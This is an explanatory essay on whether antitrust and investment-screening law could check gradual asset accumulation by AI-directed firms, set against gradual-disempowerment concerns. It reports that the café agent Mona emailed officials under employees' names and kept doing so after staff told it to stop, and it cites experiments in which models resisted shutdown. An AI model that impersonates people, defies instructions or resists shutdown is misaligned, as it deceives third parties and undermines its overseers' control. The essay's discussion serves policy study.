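# Can antitrust and investment screening check asset accumulation by AI-directed firms?

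## AI-directed firms and the ways they could accumulate assets

An AI-directed firm is a company in which AI systems make the business and investment decisions, whether or not it has human owners. These systems might set prices, hire staff, choose suppliers and decide how to spend the profits, including on buying shares in other companies or entire companies. Most large economies have laws that let public authorities review corporate purchases and block some of them, but legislators wrote these laws with human-run buyers in mind. Nobody has yet tested whether these laws would let an authority notice and stop an AI-directed firm's gradual accumulation of assets.

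Company law keeps ownership apart from management: shareholders own a company, while directors and the managers they appoint run it. An AI can therefore take over the running of a company without any change in who owns it. That leaves room for three arrangements:

- Human owners follow AI advice. The system recommends and a person decides. If that person accepts every recommendation, the AI directs the firm in substance, though an outsider would find this hard to establish.
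- Human owners leave the decisions to an AI. They collect the profit and can still switch the system off or sell the company, but they take no part in ordinary decisions, which may include purchases.
- The firm has no human owner. The chain of ownership leads to no person, for instance because two companies own each other. Legal scholars have proposed ways to build such a company out of existing legal forms, but no working example has come to public notice.

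The first "AI chief executives" had advisory roles. NetDragon Websoft, a Chinese gaming company, named a virtual executive called Tang Yu as its rotating CEO, and the spirits company Dictador appointed a humanoid robot called Mika. Human executives kept the major decisions at both companies, according to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026). Much smaller businesses were the first to delegate substantially to AI.

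### What AI systems have run so far

In 2025, the AI developer Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in its San Francisco office for about a month, in an experiment called *Project Vend*. The shop was a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Staff of Andon Labs, an AI testing start-up, restocked the shelves and acted as the wholesaler. Anthropic's instructions described the model as the owner of the business, but this had no legal effect. The business lost money. Claude sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, let customers talk it into discounts, and passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online. Anthropic attributed many of these failures to missing tools and thought most of the failures could be fixed.

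Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists seven vending machines with total sales of a little over $14,000. In *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, Lichtenberg (2026) reported that Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said in June 2026 that humans could probably not do much better at the vending business. Petersson gave no financial accounts to support the remark. Reporters at The Wall Street Journal had earlier talked one of the machines into giving away its whole stock.

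The company's San Francisco shop, Andon Market, opened in spring 2026. Andon Labs leased the premises for three years and put an AI agent called Luna in charge, with a starting budget of $100,000, a company payment card and internet access. Luna's task was to set up a shop and run it profitably. It picked the stock, set the opening hours and hired the staff. In August it recommended dismissing a worker who had come late to 17 of 23 shifts, but only after the lab had asked it to look up an attendance policy that Luna had written and lost track of. People at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out, according to Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*. By September the $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000 and revenue was far below the cost of running the AI, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which draws on a reporter's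 visit.

A café in Stockholm followed in mid-April 2026, run by an agent called Mona that uses Google's Gemini model. Mona had a budget of $21,000. Within a month it had spent more than $16,000 and made $5,700 in sales (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*). It arranged the electricity and secured a permit for outdoor seating, but it bought 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. In November the café was still not making a profit. It had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and on many of those days the AI cost at least as much to run as the café took in (Tuutti, 2026, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*).

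Humans or human-owned companies held every legal position in these businesses. Andon Labs supplied the money and employed the workers in both cities. It also signed the Stockholm lease, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* reports that the two founders signed the San Francisco lease. Andon Market's website nonetheless advertises an "AI-owned boutique" and lists Luna as "Owner", so an official who relied on it would misidentify the owner.

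Skyfall AI, a San Francisco start-up, has come closer to accumulating assets by purchase. In July 2026 it announced that it would spend up to $1 million on a small online business, give its AI control of pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations, and try to double revenue within six months. People would keep the legal duties, such as signing the acquisition documents and filing taxes, PYMNTS reported. By 9 November the company had bought three small digital businesses, and a network of AI agents called Steve was running them. A human owner sets the direction and approves the most important decisions. *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that one business had raised its monthly revenue by 127.7%, another's revenue was 3% below its level at purchase, and the third was too new to judge. Stanciuc also describes how Steve rewrote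 its own rules and added a coordinating agent after two agents kept passing the same task back and forth. The decision-maker in such a firm can therefore be a group of programs that changes over time.

AI systems manage far larger sums in finance, with more human involvement. Bridgewater Associates, a US hedge fund manager, formed an AI division in early 2023, as Fortune (2024) reported, and the following year launched a fund of about $2 billion that relies mainly on machine learning to find profitable trades. People still handle risk, data and trade execution, according to Hedgeweek. Bridgewater's *AIA Labs* states that the firm's AI systems manage "billions of dollars", and HedgeCo.Net's *Bridgewater* (2026) reported that the strategy had passed $5 billion.

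In October 2025, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, presented an AI member of its board, SKAI. Marabai (2025) reported in *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* that SKAI can vote on strategic, financial and governance matters. UNN's *AI model becomes a member of the board of directors* puts the fund's assets at $81 billion, but SKAI is one voting member of a board, and the prime minister chaired the first meeting in which it took part, according to the office of the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan.

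The AI systems with the most autonomy have run businesses worth tens of thousands of dollars, while people still do much of the work in businesses involving billions. This gap may not last. In September 2026, Andon Labs opened a waiting list for Pion, an agent meant to run any company, with access to email, phone and banking. Petersson guessed in June that AI could fully replace the people running a company like Walmart in about two years.

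### Six routes to a larger holding

An AI-directed firm could grow by the same means as any other company. Some of these means are easier for authorities to see than others, and a firm can use several at once.

1. Reinvested profit. The firm keeps its earnings and expands the business it already has. Nobody sells it a company, so there is no acquisition to review.
2. New facilities. The firm builds or leases shops, warehouses, factories or data centres. Andon Market is a very small example. Planning and licensing officials may hear of each site, but they have no reason to add the sites up.
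3. Many small purchases. Lawyers call these serial acquisitions: a series of purchases by one buyer, each small, that add up to a large holding. Management overhead makes small companies expensive to buy and run, and PYMNTS points out that an AI manager could reduce it. If that proves right, buying hundreds of small firms becomes attractive to buyers who would not have bothered before.
4. Minority stakes, meaning holdings of less than half of a company's shares or votes. A stake of 15% can bring a seat on the board, and where the other shareholders are scattered it can bring a good deal of influence.
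5. Contracts and licences. A long lease, an exclusive supply agreement or a licence to use a technology gives a firm the use of an asset that still belongs to somebody else. Luna already sells some artists' work on consignment, meaning that the store offers goods it has not bought, according to *On Running a Real Business*, a post in the agent's name.
6. Holdings through foreign vehicles. The firm sets up a company or fund abroad and buys through that. The country where the asset lies then has a foreign buyer in front of it, and the people or systems behind the buyer may be out of its reach.

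Reinvestment is the easiest of these to underrate. Suppose a firm starts with $1 billion and reinvests everything at a return of 30% a year. After ten years it holds $1 billion × 1.30¹⁰, or about $13.8 billion. If all the assets in the economy grow by 5% a year, the total is 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63 times as large by then, so the firm's share of the whole has risen by a factor of

(1.30 / 1.05)¹⁰ ≈ 8.5.

If the economy's assets start at $100 trillion, the firm's share grows from 0.001% to about 0.0085% in the ten years, which hardly anyone would notice. At the same rates, it would reach 1% after about 32 years. A hundred such firms would together grow from 0.1% to about 0.85% in the first decade. Economists use the term "aggregate concentration" for the share of a whole economy's assets held by a few owners, as distinct from shares of a single market. The hundred firms could all have different owners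 and still behave alike if they ran on the same model. Anthropic raised a version of this concern in *Project Vend*, noting that agents built on similar models may go wrong for similar reasons.

The result depends heavily on the assumed return. At 10% a year, the firm's share would rise by only about 60% over the decade. Very few companies earn 30% for that long, because the best opportunities run out and rivals copy what works, and most of the AI-run businesses described above have yet to earn anything. A firm that earned 30% but paid five-sixths of its profit to its owners as dividends would grow at 5%, the same rate as the economy. Human owners who want an income therefore slow accumulation, and this limit does not apply to a firm without human owners.

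### Whether human ownership would protect people

Much of the recent worry about this kind of growth goes back to *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues. They argue that economies and states have served human interests partly because they needed people. Companies needed workers and customers, and governments needed taxpayers and soldiers. As AI systems take over the work, people lose the leverage that came with being needed, and formal controls such as voting and consumer choice weaken too. This can happen as each company hands over a few more decisions because its competitors have done so, without any AI seizing anything. The resulting economic power then affects politics and culture, which makes the change harder to reverse. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of human influence could become permanent.

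One reply is that people would still own the companies. The essayist L Rudolf L argued in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (2024) that once AI can do people's work, money buys results more directly, so the owners of capital become more powerful. On this view, the people at risk are those who own little, not shareholders. Beren Millidge argued the opposite in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2025). A share is a claim that others have to honour. Shareholders can vote, sue or sell, but to do any of these well they need to know what the company is doing. If AI systems write the accounts, draft the strategy and propose the purchases, owners may end up approving whatever they receive. Owners who check everything will also be slower than competitors who don't.

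The disagreement is over whether the AI faithfully serves the owners and whether they could tell if it stopped. The small businesses offer a little evidence on both points. Andon Labs could overrule Luna at any time, and its staff carried out the dismissal themselves. But Mona emailed Stockholm's alcohol licensing officials under a human employee's name, reasoning that they would answer a person faster, and did so again under another colleague's name after staff had told it to stop. An attentive owner can catch this in a café, but it would be harder in a group with two hundred subsidiaries. An official who relied on the name signed on the email would have been wrong about who was making the decisions.

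Even if an AI were perfectly obedient and its owner kept control, everyone else could face the same concentration of wealth. The owner could instruct the AI to grow as fast as possible, and it would accumulate assets on the owner's behalf.

AI-run firms with human owners could also bring benefits. Cheap and tireless management could sustain small businesses that nobody wants to run, and lower costs may mean lower prices. Anthropic expects that success in trials like its own would point to ways for existing businesses to grow faster. Petersson told Lichtenberg that companies with no human staff would threaten incumbents by undercutting them, and competition authorities usually welcome entrants that do so. In *First in the Region* (2025), Kazakhstan's fund, Samruk-Kazyna, presented its AI board member as a way to improve transparency and the quality of governance. The evidence for these benefits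 is still thin. Only one of Skyfall's three businesses has clearly done better under AI management. But the argument is sound within its limits, and it counts against any rule that treats growth by an AI-directed firm as suspect in itself. It is weaker for firms that no human owns, because no human receives their profits.

### The existing checks and what they would need

Merger control law allows competition authorities to review acquisitions and block or undo them. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice share this task, and in the European Union, the European Commission handles the largest deals. Buyers must report purchases above a certain size, usually before completing them. Officials then examine whether the deal would harm competition in a particular market, for example by removing a close rival. Their assessment normally does not depend on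 whether a person or a program chose the target.

Concentration limits cap what one owner may hold, even without proof of harm to competition. For example, US banking law generally bars a bank from buying a bank in another state if the combined group would hold more than 10% of the deposits in the country's insured banks. This limit does not apply to a bank that passes 10% by attracting customers. Such limits mostly apply to single industries, and neither the United States nor the European Union caps the share of the whole economy that one owner may hold. General monopoly law covers more industries, but it only forbids certain conduct by dominant companies and does not limit their size.

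Investment screening is government review of investments, mostly foreign ones, for risks to national security. In the US, this is the job of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of departments and agencies chaired by the Treasury. It can attach conditions to a deal or refer it to the president, who can prohibit it. Officials do not have to show harm to any market, and they can review some minority stakes as well as full takeovers. But CFIUS ordinarily cannot review a purchase by an American company with American owners.

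No merger or screening decision about an AI-directed buyer has come to light, so evidence about how these laws would perform has to come from human-run buyers. The analogy is close where a rule depends on the size or type of a deal. It is looser where a rule depends on who controls the buyer. In either case, a check on gradual accumulation works only if it meets four conditions, and failing one of them is enough to let a purchase through:

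1. The authority learns of the purchase. Skyfall's first acquisitions were far too small for US merger law to require a report, and a firm that grows by reinvestment has no purchase to report at all.
2. The authority has legal power over it. A competition agency may know all about a supply contract and still be unable to treat it as a merger, and a screening body may know about a domestic buyer that it cannot review.
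3. The law supplies a ground to forbid it. Someone who buys one bakery in each of three hundred towns may harm competition in none of them, however large the total becomes.
4. The authority acts in time. An investigation can take months, during which an AI-directed firm could prepare dozens of further deals in parallel. Once a buyer has merged staff, customers and equipment into its own business, a court that orders a sale may find no separate company left to sell.

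## Who counts as the owner when an AI makes the decisions

Competition authorities identify a buyer from the documents it files. A US merger filing names the buyer and whoever controls it, so that officials can add up everything under the same control. The legal tests for control depend on votes, profits and rights of appointment. An AI can make every decision in a firm, including what to buy, without changing the result of any of these tests.

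### The ultimate parent entity

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 (HSR Act) requires buyers to report large US acquisitions before closing them. At the head of a group of companies stands its "ultimate parent entity", which the Federal Trade Commission's rules define as an entity that no other entity controls. Its holdings and those of everything it controls count together, so a group cannot make a purchase look smaller by dividing it among ten subsidiaries. One entity controls another if it has any of the following:

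- half or more of the votes in a corporation;
- a contractual right to name half or more of a corporation's directors, or of the trustees of certain trusts;
- a right to half or more of the profits of an unincorporated business, such as a partnership or a limited liability company (LLC), or to half or more of its assets if it closes down.

Suppose Maria holds 60% of the shares in a holding company. The holding company has 50% of the votes in a chain of bakeries and 40% of the votes in a flour mill, whose other shareholders are scattered. Maria is the ultimate parent of the holding company and the bakeries. The mill is its own ultimate parent, even if the holding company's 40% is enough to decide every shareholder vote in practice.

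An AI cannot appear anywhere in this chain. The rules list the kinds of entity that count, from natural persons to corporations, trusts and clubs, and software is not among them. Nor does running a business amount to controlling it. A manager with full authority over an LLC and a right to a tenth of its profits does not control it under the HSR Act, so replacing that manager with an AI makes no difference to the filing. (CFIUS, by contrast, treats practical power over important decisions as control.)

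The test can also treat firms run by the same AI as unrelated. If three friends own equal shares of each of fifty corporations, and one AI system runs them all, nobody controls any of them under the test, so the HSR Act treats them as fifty separate buyers. But the rules let the agencies disregard a structure that somebody chose in order to avoid reporting. It is an open question how this would apply if the AI chose the structure and the owners never asked why.

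### The human behind the company

A beneficial owner is the human who ultimately owns or controls a company. Governments began collecting these names mainly to fight money laundering and tax evasion, but officials who review mergers or screen investments could use them too. In the United States, the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most small companies to report their beneficial owners to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). A person qualified by owning at least 25% of the company or by exercising "substantial control" over it. Substantial control covers senior officers, people who can appoint or remove them, and people who direct important decisions such as major investments. This test addresses who makes a company's decisions much more directly than the HSR Act does, but only a human can qualify as a beneficial owner.

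FinCEN had expected ownership reports from about 32 million companies. In March 2025 it exempted every company formed in the United States, so only companies formed abroad that register to do business in a US state must report, and they do not have to name American owners. The exemptions still stood in January 2026, according to *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), a law article on identifying AI agents. State records do little to fill the gap. Arbel and colleagues point out that a person forming an LLC in Delaware or Wyoming has to give the state an address and a registered agent, but does not have to name an owner.

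Britain keeps a public register of people with significant control, which normally means more than a quarter of the shares or votes, or the right to appoint most of the board. If no individual qualifies as an owner, EU law requires the company to identify its senior managers instead. That works for a large listed company with thousands of small shareholders, but if an AI manages the company, there may be no suitable person to list.

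The table applies the two kinds of test to the ways an AI can direct a firm.

| Who directs the firm | Ultimate parent entity (HSR Act) | Beneficial owner |
|---|---|---|
| Human owners follow AI advice | An owner with half or more; failing that, the company itself | The larger owners and the officers, with no sign of the AI |
| Human owners leave the decisions to an AI | The same answer, possibly a person who has never heard of the purchase | The passive owners, plus anyone who can still appoint or dismiss managers |
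| The firm has no human owner | The company itself, or no clear answer if two companies own each other | Nobody, unless a human serves as an officer |

These answers cover companies that have to report. An ordinary American company no longer names its beneficial owners to FinCEN at all.

Treating a passive human as the owner often works well enough. If one investor owns forty AI-run companies outright, the HSR Act correctly groups them together, and the agencies have somebody to question. Officials will find it harder to learn why the firm is buying. In a normal merger investigation they read executives' emails and take their testimony, but a passive owner has few relevant emails and little to testify about. The best evidence of the firm's plans would be the AI's records, if anyone kept them.

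### Companies without members

In a series of articles that began in 2014, Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued that US company law already allows a company with no human behind it. The method uses an LLC, whose owners are known as members, and takes four steps:

1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The LLC adopts an operating agreement, the contract that governs its internal affairs, which commits it to do whatever a particular AI system decides.
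3. The person transfers money or other assets to the LLC.
4. The person withdraws, leaving a company with property and no members.

The software still has no legal personality of its own, but its decisions bind a company that can own property, sign contracts and sue. Under the uniform statute on which many states model their LLC law, an LLC dissolves after 90 days without members. Bayern reads this as a default rule that the operating agreement can override. In case a court disagreed, he also proposed using two LLCs that follow the same software, with each the only member of the other, so that both have a member but no human is a member of either.

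Delaware's corporation statute requires every director to be a natural person, but a human director can approve everything an AI proposes, and an LLC needs no board. Arbel and colleagues also note that Wyoming and Tennessee have passed statutes for decentralised autonomous organisations, whose members can govern them through software. John Nay, who now runs the AI company Norm Ai, argued in a 2023 essay in Science that the law of several states does not clearly prevent an AI from operating a company with no human in charge.

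In "Algorithmic Entities" (2018), Lynn LoPucki accepted Bayern's reasoning and found the result alarming. An algorithm can use a company's identity to trade and build up wealth while hiding that no human controls it. LoPucki expected companies controlled by algorithms to do best in crime, since an algorithm cannot go to prison. He also doubted that governments could identify them, because US states do not know who controls the companies they register, and a company can move if its jurisdiction becomes strict.

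Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who examined Bayern's method in 2018, raised the main legal objection. He argued that legislators assumed that an LLC would have members, and that judges should not treat a gap in the drafting as permission for something nobody proposed. The method also faces practical objections, since banks must identify their customers, somebody has to file the taxes, and the founder must give the assets away for good. Few investors would do that, though someone with a cause to support or something to hide might. No court has ruled on a company of this kind.

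Merger control would still apply to an LLC without members. Nobody has a right to its profits, so it would be its own ultimate parent. It would have to report large purchases like any other buyer, and a court could freeze or seize its assets. Two LLCs that own each other are harder to classify, because each controls the other and neither is an entity "that no other entity controls". Officials would probably treat the pair as one buyer, though the rules do not provide for the case. If the same software ran fifty memberless LLCs, each would count as a separate buyer, like each of the three friends' corporations.

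### Argentina's automated companies

Argentina's government sent Congress a bill on 29 May 2026 to replace the companies law in force since 1972. The bill would recognise companies run by AI agents, and human shareholders would be optional. President Javier Milei promoted it abroad as a way to attract AI businesses. It nonetheless kept several humans in place, as The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026) describes. Even the most autonomous form, modelled on a DAO, needed:

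- a legal representative for acts that require a person's signature;
- a promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation;
- a compliance officer wherever money-laundering rules apply.

Directors who configured or supervised an AI system would also remain responsible for what it did. The law professor Carlos Fossaceca similarly writes in *Algocracia y DAO* that an administrator is liable for harm from deliberate wrongdoing, abuse of powers or breach of the company's rules.

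None of these people would necessarily choose what the company buys. A legal representative can sign for a purchase without having assessed it, and the promoter's unlimited liability covers the company's start, when it owns least. An automated company would have to declare its automation in its charter and carry the word "Automatizada" in its name. Arbel and colleagues call this "a label, not a leash" in *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. The bill would make a company pay from its own assets for harm its AI agents cause, but without a register linking agents to companies, a victim may not know which company to sue.

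The historian Yuval Noah Harari attacked the plan because it would remove the clearly accountable human from a company's decisions. Milei replied that a defined legal category would make AI-run businesses easier for regulators to supervise. Deregulation minister Federico Sturzenegger told the Senate there was no reason to think the new companies would be less safe (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). Critics at the hearing raised concerns about liability, state control, money laundering and jobs (Muñoz, 2026, *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*).

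The government gave way on 19 August, when Patricia Bullrich, who leads its bloc in the Senate, announced that automated companies would need somebody responsible for them. This rules out the fully autonomous version. Bullrich promised control that was "concrete, physical, human", but El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reports that the requirement is for a natural or legal person, and Bullrich described a management body with at least one *legal* person competent to control automated systems. A legal person can be a company, so one AI-directed firm could serve as the responsible person for another unless the final text rules this out.

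The bill was then still in committee, and iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026) reported that the full Senate would not take it up before the second week of September. Beraza's *El proyecto de Sturzenegger que Bullrich busca destrabar* (2026) reported that the government's allies were still negotiating changes on 29 August to win enough votes. A separate bill in the lower house (Cámara de Diputados), the *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, also covers automated companies and sets rules on identifying real owners and on human responsibility.

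### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

Delaware, the legal home of many large US corporations, is considering a more cautious experiment. According to Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, a state committee proposed legislation in 2026 for an "artificial intelligence company" (AIC), and lawmakers are likely to introduce the bill in 2027. Nay and Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, set out the plan in *Fortune*. Both have a stake in it, because Nay's company, Norm Ai, leads the partnership developing the framework, and Patibanda-Sanchez would sit on the committee that admits companies.

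*Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) describes a company whose daily affairs an AI agent would manage. The company could own property, take on debts, sue and be sued. Its single member, either a person or another company, would have to keep it adequately funded. The member would be liable for the company's debts only after failing to fund it, or after using it for fraud or a wilful breach of the law. The company would have to keep a log of its activities and tell anyone it deals with that it is part of a temporary test. It could not engage in banking, and officials could suspend it or ask a court to dissolve it. The programme would end after 30 months.

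The single-member rule is the most useful feature for merger control, because that member would have the right to all the profits and the HSR Act would therefore count the AIC together with everything else the member controls. The log could supply the evidence about plans and motives that a passive owner lacks. But the member can itself be a company, so the rule does not guarantee a human at the top of the ownership chain. The plan would also cover only firms that apply to join, so an existing LLC that hands its decisions to an AI would stay outside it. The promised protection may attract applicants, though Jenkins reports that the law professor Ann Lipton doubts the AIC would shield its owner.

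### The A-corp

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a permanent and eventually compulsory legal form that humans would own and AIs would run. They start from the problem that AI agents are hard to tell apart. An agent may launch seventeen copies of itself for one task, hire models from other developers and shut them all down within minutes. When something goes wrong, investigators first have to establish which AI did it and on whose behalf.

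The article divides this question into two problems. "Thin" identity links each action of an AI to a human who can answer for it. "Thick" identity distinguishes agents from one another by finding groups of AI systems that pursue a stable and coherent set of goals. The article argues that thin identity will not be enough, because people delegate to agents to avoid supervising every step, and punishing an owner who could not have prevented the harm does not deter such harm. It proposes that the law act on the AI's own incentives by taking away resources the AI needs for its goals.

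In outline, the scheme would require humans to register an A-corp and disclose that they own it. A later change of ownership would take effect only once it is on the public record. The company would receive an identification number and a digital certificate, a cryptographic key that proves a message comes from the company. The owner would give the key to an AI manager, which could issue limited permissions to other AIs, such as spending up to $100, and withdraw them at any time. A bank or supplier would check an agent's credential against a national registry before dealing with it. Only actions with a valid credential would count as the company's, and each would leave a signed record that leads back to the owners.

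This arrangement is supposed to produce thick identity without officials having to examine any AI's goals. An AI manager that shares its key with an agent pursuing other goals risks losing the company's assets, so it has reason to delegate carefully. Arbel and colleagues predict that A-corps that delegate badly will run out of money, and that those that survive will behave like single agents and respond to fines and lawsuits. The analogy with human companies offers some support for this prediction, but it concerns markets that do not yet exist.

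The registry would be very useful to a merger authority because it would supply a current list of AI-run firms and their owners, which no US agency has now. It could also record the limits of an agent's authority by asset class and amount. Legislators could build on those limits by denying an agent the authority to buy another company until a human had confirmed that any required filing was complete. The registry proposal does not include this rule, but its design could accommodate it.

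In response to the worry that A-corps will gradually accumulate much of the economy, the article argues that governments can tax them, keep them out of critical sectors or tie their permitted size to their record of good conduct. But in their argument about gradual disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues expect concentrated economic power to weaken the political institutions that would have to adopt such measures. The measures would therefore be easiest to use while A-corps are still small. The article also mentions that owners might let a successful AI manager spend part of the company's assets on the AI's own goals, as a kind of salary, in which case a human would still nominally own the money.

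Arbel and colleagues doubt that firms would widely adopt the scheme voluntarily. Some counterparties prefer not to know whom they are dealing with, and a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle did not choose to deal with it. Arbel and colleagues would therefore require AI agents to carry credentials and businesses to check them, with penalties for violations on either side. A government could start with finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure.

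### One model, many owners

Suppose a thousand companies with unrelated owners all run on copies of one model, and the copies all rate warehouses as cheap. Within a year, the companies buy a large share of a country's warehouses. The HSR Act treats them as a thousand separate buyers because nobody has half the votes or profits in more than one.

One part of the HSR rules comes close to counting by decision-maker. Since 2011 a buyer has had to report some of the holdings of its "associates", which include any entity with the right to manage the buyer's operations or investments, and other entities under the same management. The agencies had investment funds in mind, since one manager often directs many funds without owning them. An AI system cannot be an associate, but the company that operates it might be. The rule could apply if Andon Labs signed contracts giving it the right to run a hundred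 businesses with its agent Pion. It probably would not apply if the owners licensed the software and kept the right to overrule it. The rule only adds information to a report that is already due, and does not combine the firms' purchases to decide whether anyone must report.

Other laws treat buyers who act together as one. US securities law treats people who form a group to acquire a company's shares as one holder, who must disclose a stake above 5%. Britain's Takeover Code covers people who cooperate to gain control of a company under an agreement or understanding, even an informal one. UK merger law lets the competition authority treat people who act together to secure control of a business as one person. If copies of a model messaged each other and agreed on a joint bid, their owners might fall under these rules, although it is uncertain whether a court would attribute to an owner an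 understanding reached only between the copies. If the copies did not communicate, the only evidence would be similar behaviour, which is not normally an agreement. Takeover rules of this kind also apply only to several buyers of the same company, so they would not cover a thousand firms that each buy a different warehouse.

The closest real case is about prices. In 2024 the US Department of Justice sued RealPage, whose software recommended rents to competing landlords. The government's case relied heavily on landlords sharing confidential data through the software. RealPage settled in 2025, so the court never ruled on whether using the same program can amount to an agreement. It would be harder to bring such a case against firms whose AI managers draw only on public information and a common training history.

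It is also uncertain whether copies would behave as one buyer. Arbel and colleagues give the example of two copies of a model, one told to book a flight to Istanbul and the other to book one to Copenhagen. The copies might cooperate or compete. The article also cites experiments by Palisade Research, an AI safety group, in which models resisted shutdown more often after the researchers told them that no other copy existed. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models extend a form of self-interest to their copies. This is weak evidence for coordinated investment, since the experiments involved no money and no rival owners. Even without loyalty to each other, copies with the same forecasts and habits of reasoning would make similar purchases.

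The A-corp would not solve this problem. It can treat copies as one agent if they work inside the same A-corp, but copies in a thousand A-corps would be a thousand legal persons with separate owners. The registry that Arbel and colleagues describe records owners and keys, but they do not propose recording which model runs each company. They do mention that governments could require variety in how developers train models, to prevent a "monoculture of AI goals".

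It would be better to group firms by who controls their instructions than by which model they use. A few developers supply most of the leading models, so grouping by model could make a bakery and an airline count as one buyer because both use Claude. Under a better rule, firms would count as one buyer if the same operator sets their standing goals, can change all those goals with an update, or can halt their purchases. This would cover a management company with a hundred clients. It would not cover the thousand warehouse buyers, whose owners each wrote their own instructions. For those buyers, an authority would need to monitor the market as a whole.

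### Disclosing AI direction and naming a human

The least burdensome remedy under discussion is to make a firm disclose that an AI directs it and name a human who is responsible for it. Milei, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, and Arbel and colleagues disagree on much else, but they agree that AI agents will do business regardless and that governments are better off if the agents have a known legal form and assets a court can reach. Disclosure would help merger control because an official who knew that an AI had planned a purchase could ask at the start for its logs and instructions, and for a list of other firms under the same operator.

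Critics reply that the named human may control nothing. The Next Web reports doubts that a promoter's unlimited liability would mean much once the company makes decisions that nobody fully understands. Human-run companies have long had directors in name only. In *Official Receiver v Vass*, a case from the late 1990s, an English court disqualified a resident of the Channel Island of Sark who was nominally a director of more than a thousand companies. Each company had complied with the rule that it have a director. An AI-directed firm could hire such a person just as easily, since someone who is paid to sign has little reason to refuse.

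Disclosure also depends on firms honestly reporting who owns them and who makes their decisions. Andon Market's website calls the AI Luna the shop's owner, although humans own it, and another AI, Mona, wrote to officials under an employee's name. A firm might hide its AI's role by having a person click "approve" on each purchase and then declaring that a human decides. Owners who merely follow AI advice could truthfully declare the same, so the firms that are hardest to classify would escape the duty to disclose.

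Both weaknesses are easier to fix if the law focuses on powers instead of labels. It could require a firm to state in its filing who can stop a purchase, how many proposals that person rejected in the past year, who can replace the AI system or change its instructions, and which other firms the same operator runs. False answers would carry penalties, as false merger filings already can. The responsible person should be a human with the legal power to cancel the deal and enough information to judge it. Regulators could then identify approvals that are only a formality, such as those of someone who approved two hundred purchases in an afternoon.

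A duty of this kind would put little burden on honest firms. But it would only help an authority identify a buyer, not give it a reason to block a purchase. If the duty applied only to merger filings, it would also miss the many purchases too small to require one.

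## Which purchases merger authorities are told about

A US buyer can make most acquisitions without telling the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or the Department of Justice. FTC analysis suggests that buyers have to report only around 15–20% of deals under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Developments in Hart-Scott-Rodino Merger Review* (2026). The notification threshold, the deal size above which a buyer must report, applies to one deal at a time, so a firm that keeps each deal small can grow very large before it has to file anything.

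### The US test for a full acquisition

The FTC's guidance sets out three tests:

- Commerce. The buyer or the target takes part in commerce or affects it, as almost every business does.
- Size of transaction. After the deal, the buyer will hold shares, assets or other interests of the target worth more than $133.9 million.
- Size of person. If that value is between $133.9 million and $535.5 million, the buyer has to report only if one side has annual sales or total assets of at least $267.8 million and the other has at least $26.8 million. Above $535.5 million, the size of the parties makes no difference.

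These amounts come from the FTC's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act* (2026) and took effect on 17 February. The FTC adjusts them every year in line with gross national product.

Each side's size is measured at its ultimate parent entity, as the law firm Lowenstein Sandler explains, so a large group cannot pass as a small buyer. But a new company that nobody controls can still count as small, because under the FTC's rules a company without a regular balance sheet excludes the cash it is about to spend on the target from its own size. Suppose three friends own equal shares of a new corporation, which raises $400 million and spends it all on one business. The corporation counts as having almost no assets, so it fails the size-of-person test and does not have to report. A new LLC without members could do the same. Each company could do this only once, since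 the first target's assets would count the next time, and the agencies could object if somebody had set up the company to avoid filing.

Some deals are exempt even if they meet all three tests. The exemptions cover passive holdings of up to 10% of a company's shares, goods bought in the ordinary course of business, and gifts and inheritances. A buyer that already has half the votes in a corporation can acquire the rest without filing, according to Lex Mundi's *Global Merger Notification Guide*.

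The real estate exemptions matter more for gradual accumulation. *The HSR rollercoaster*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, lists warehouses, hotels, farmland and rented shops among the exempt property. An AI-directed firm could buy billions of dollars' worth of warehouses without a filing, as long as it did not also buy the businesses operating in them. In March 2026 the two agencies asked the public whether to remove these exemptions. A&O Shearman thinks full removal is unlikely, because the request grew out of a presidential order about single-family homes.

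### One hundred purchases and no filing

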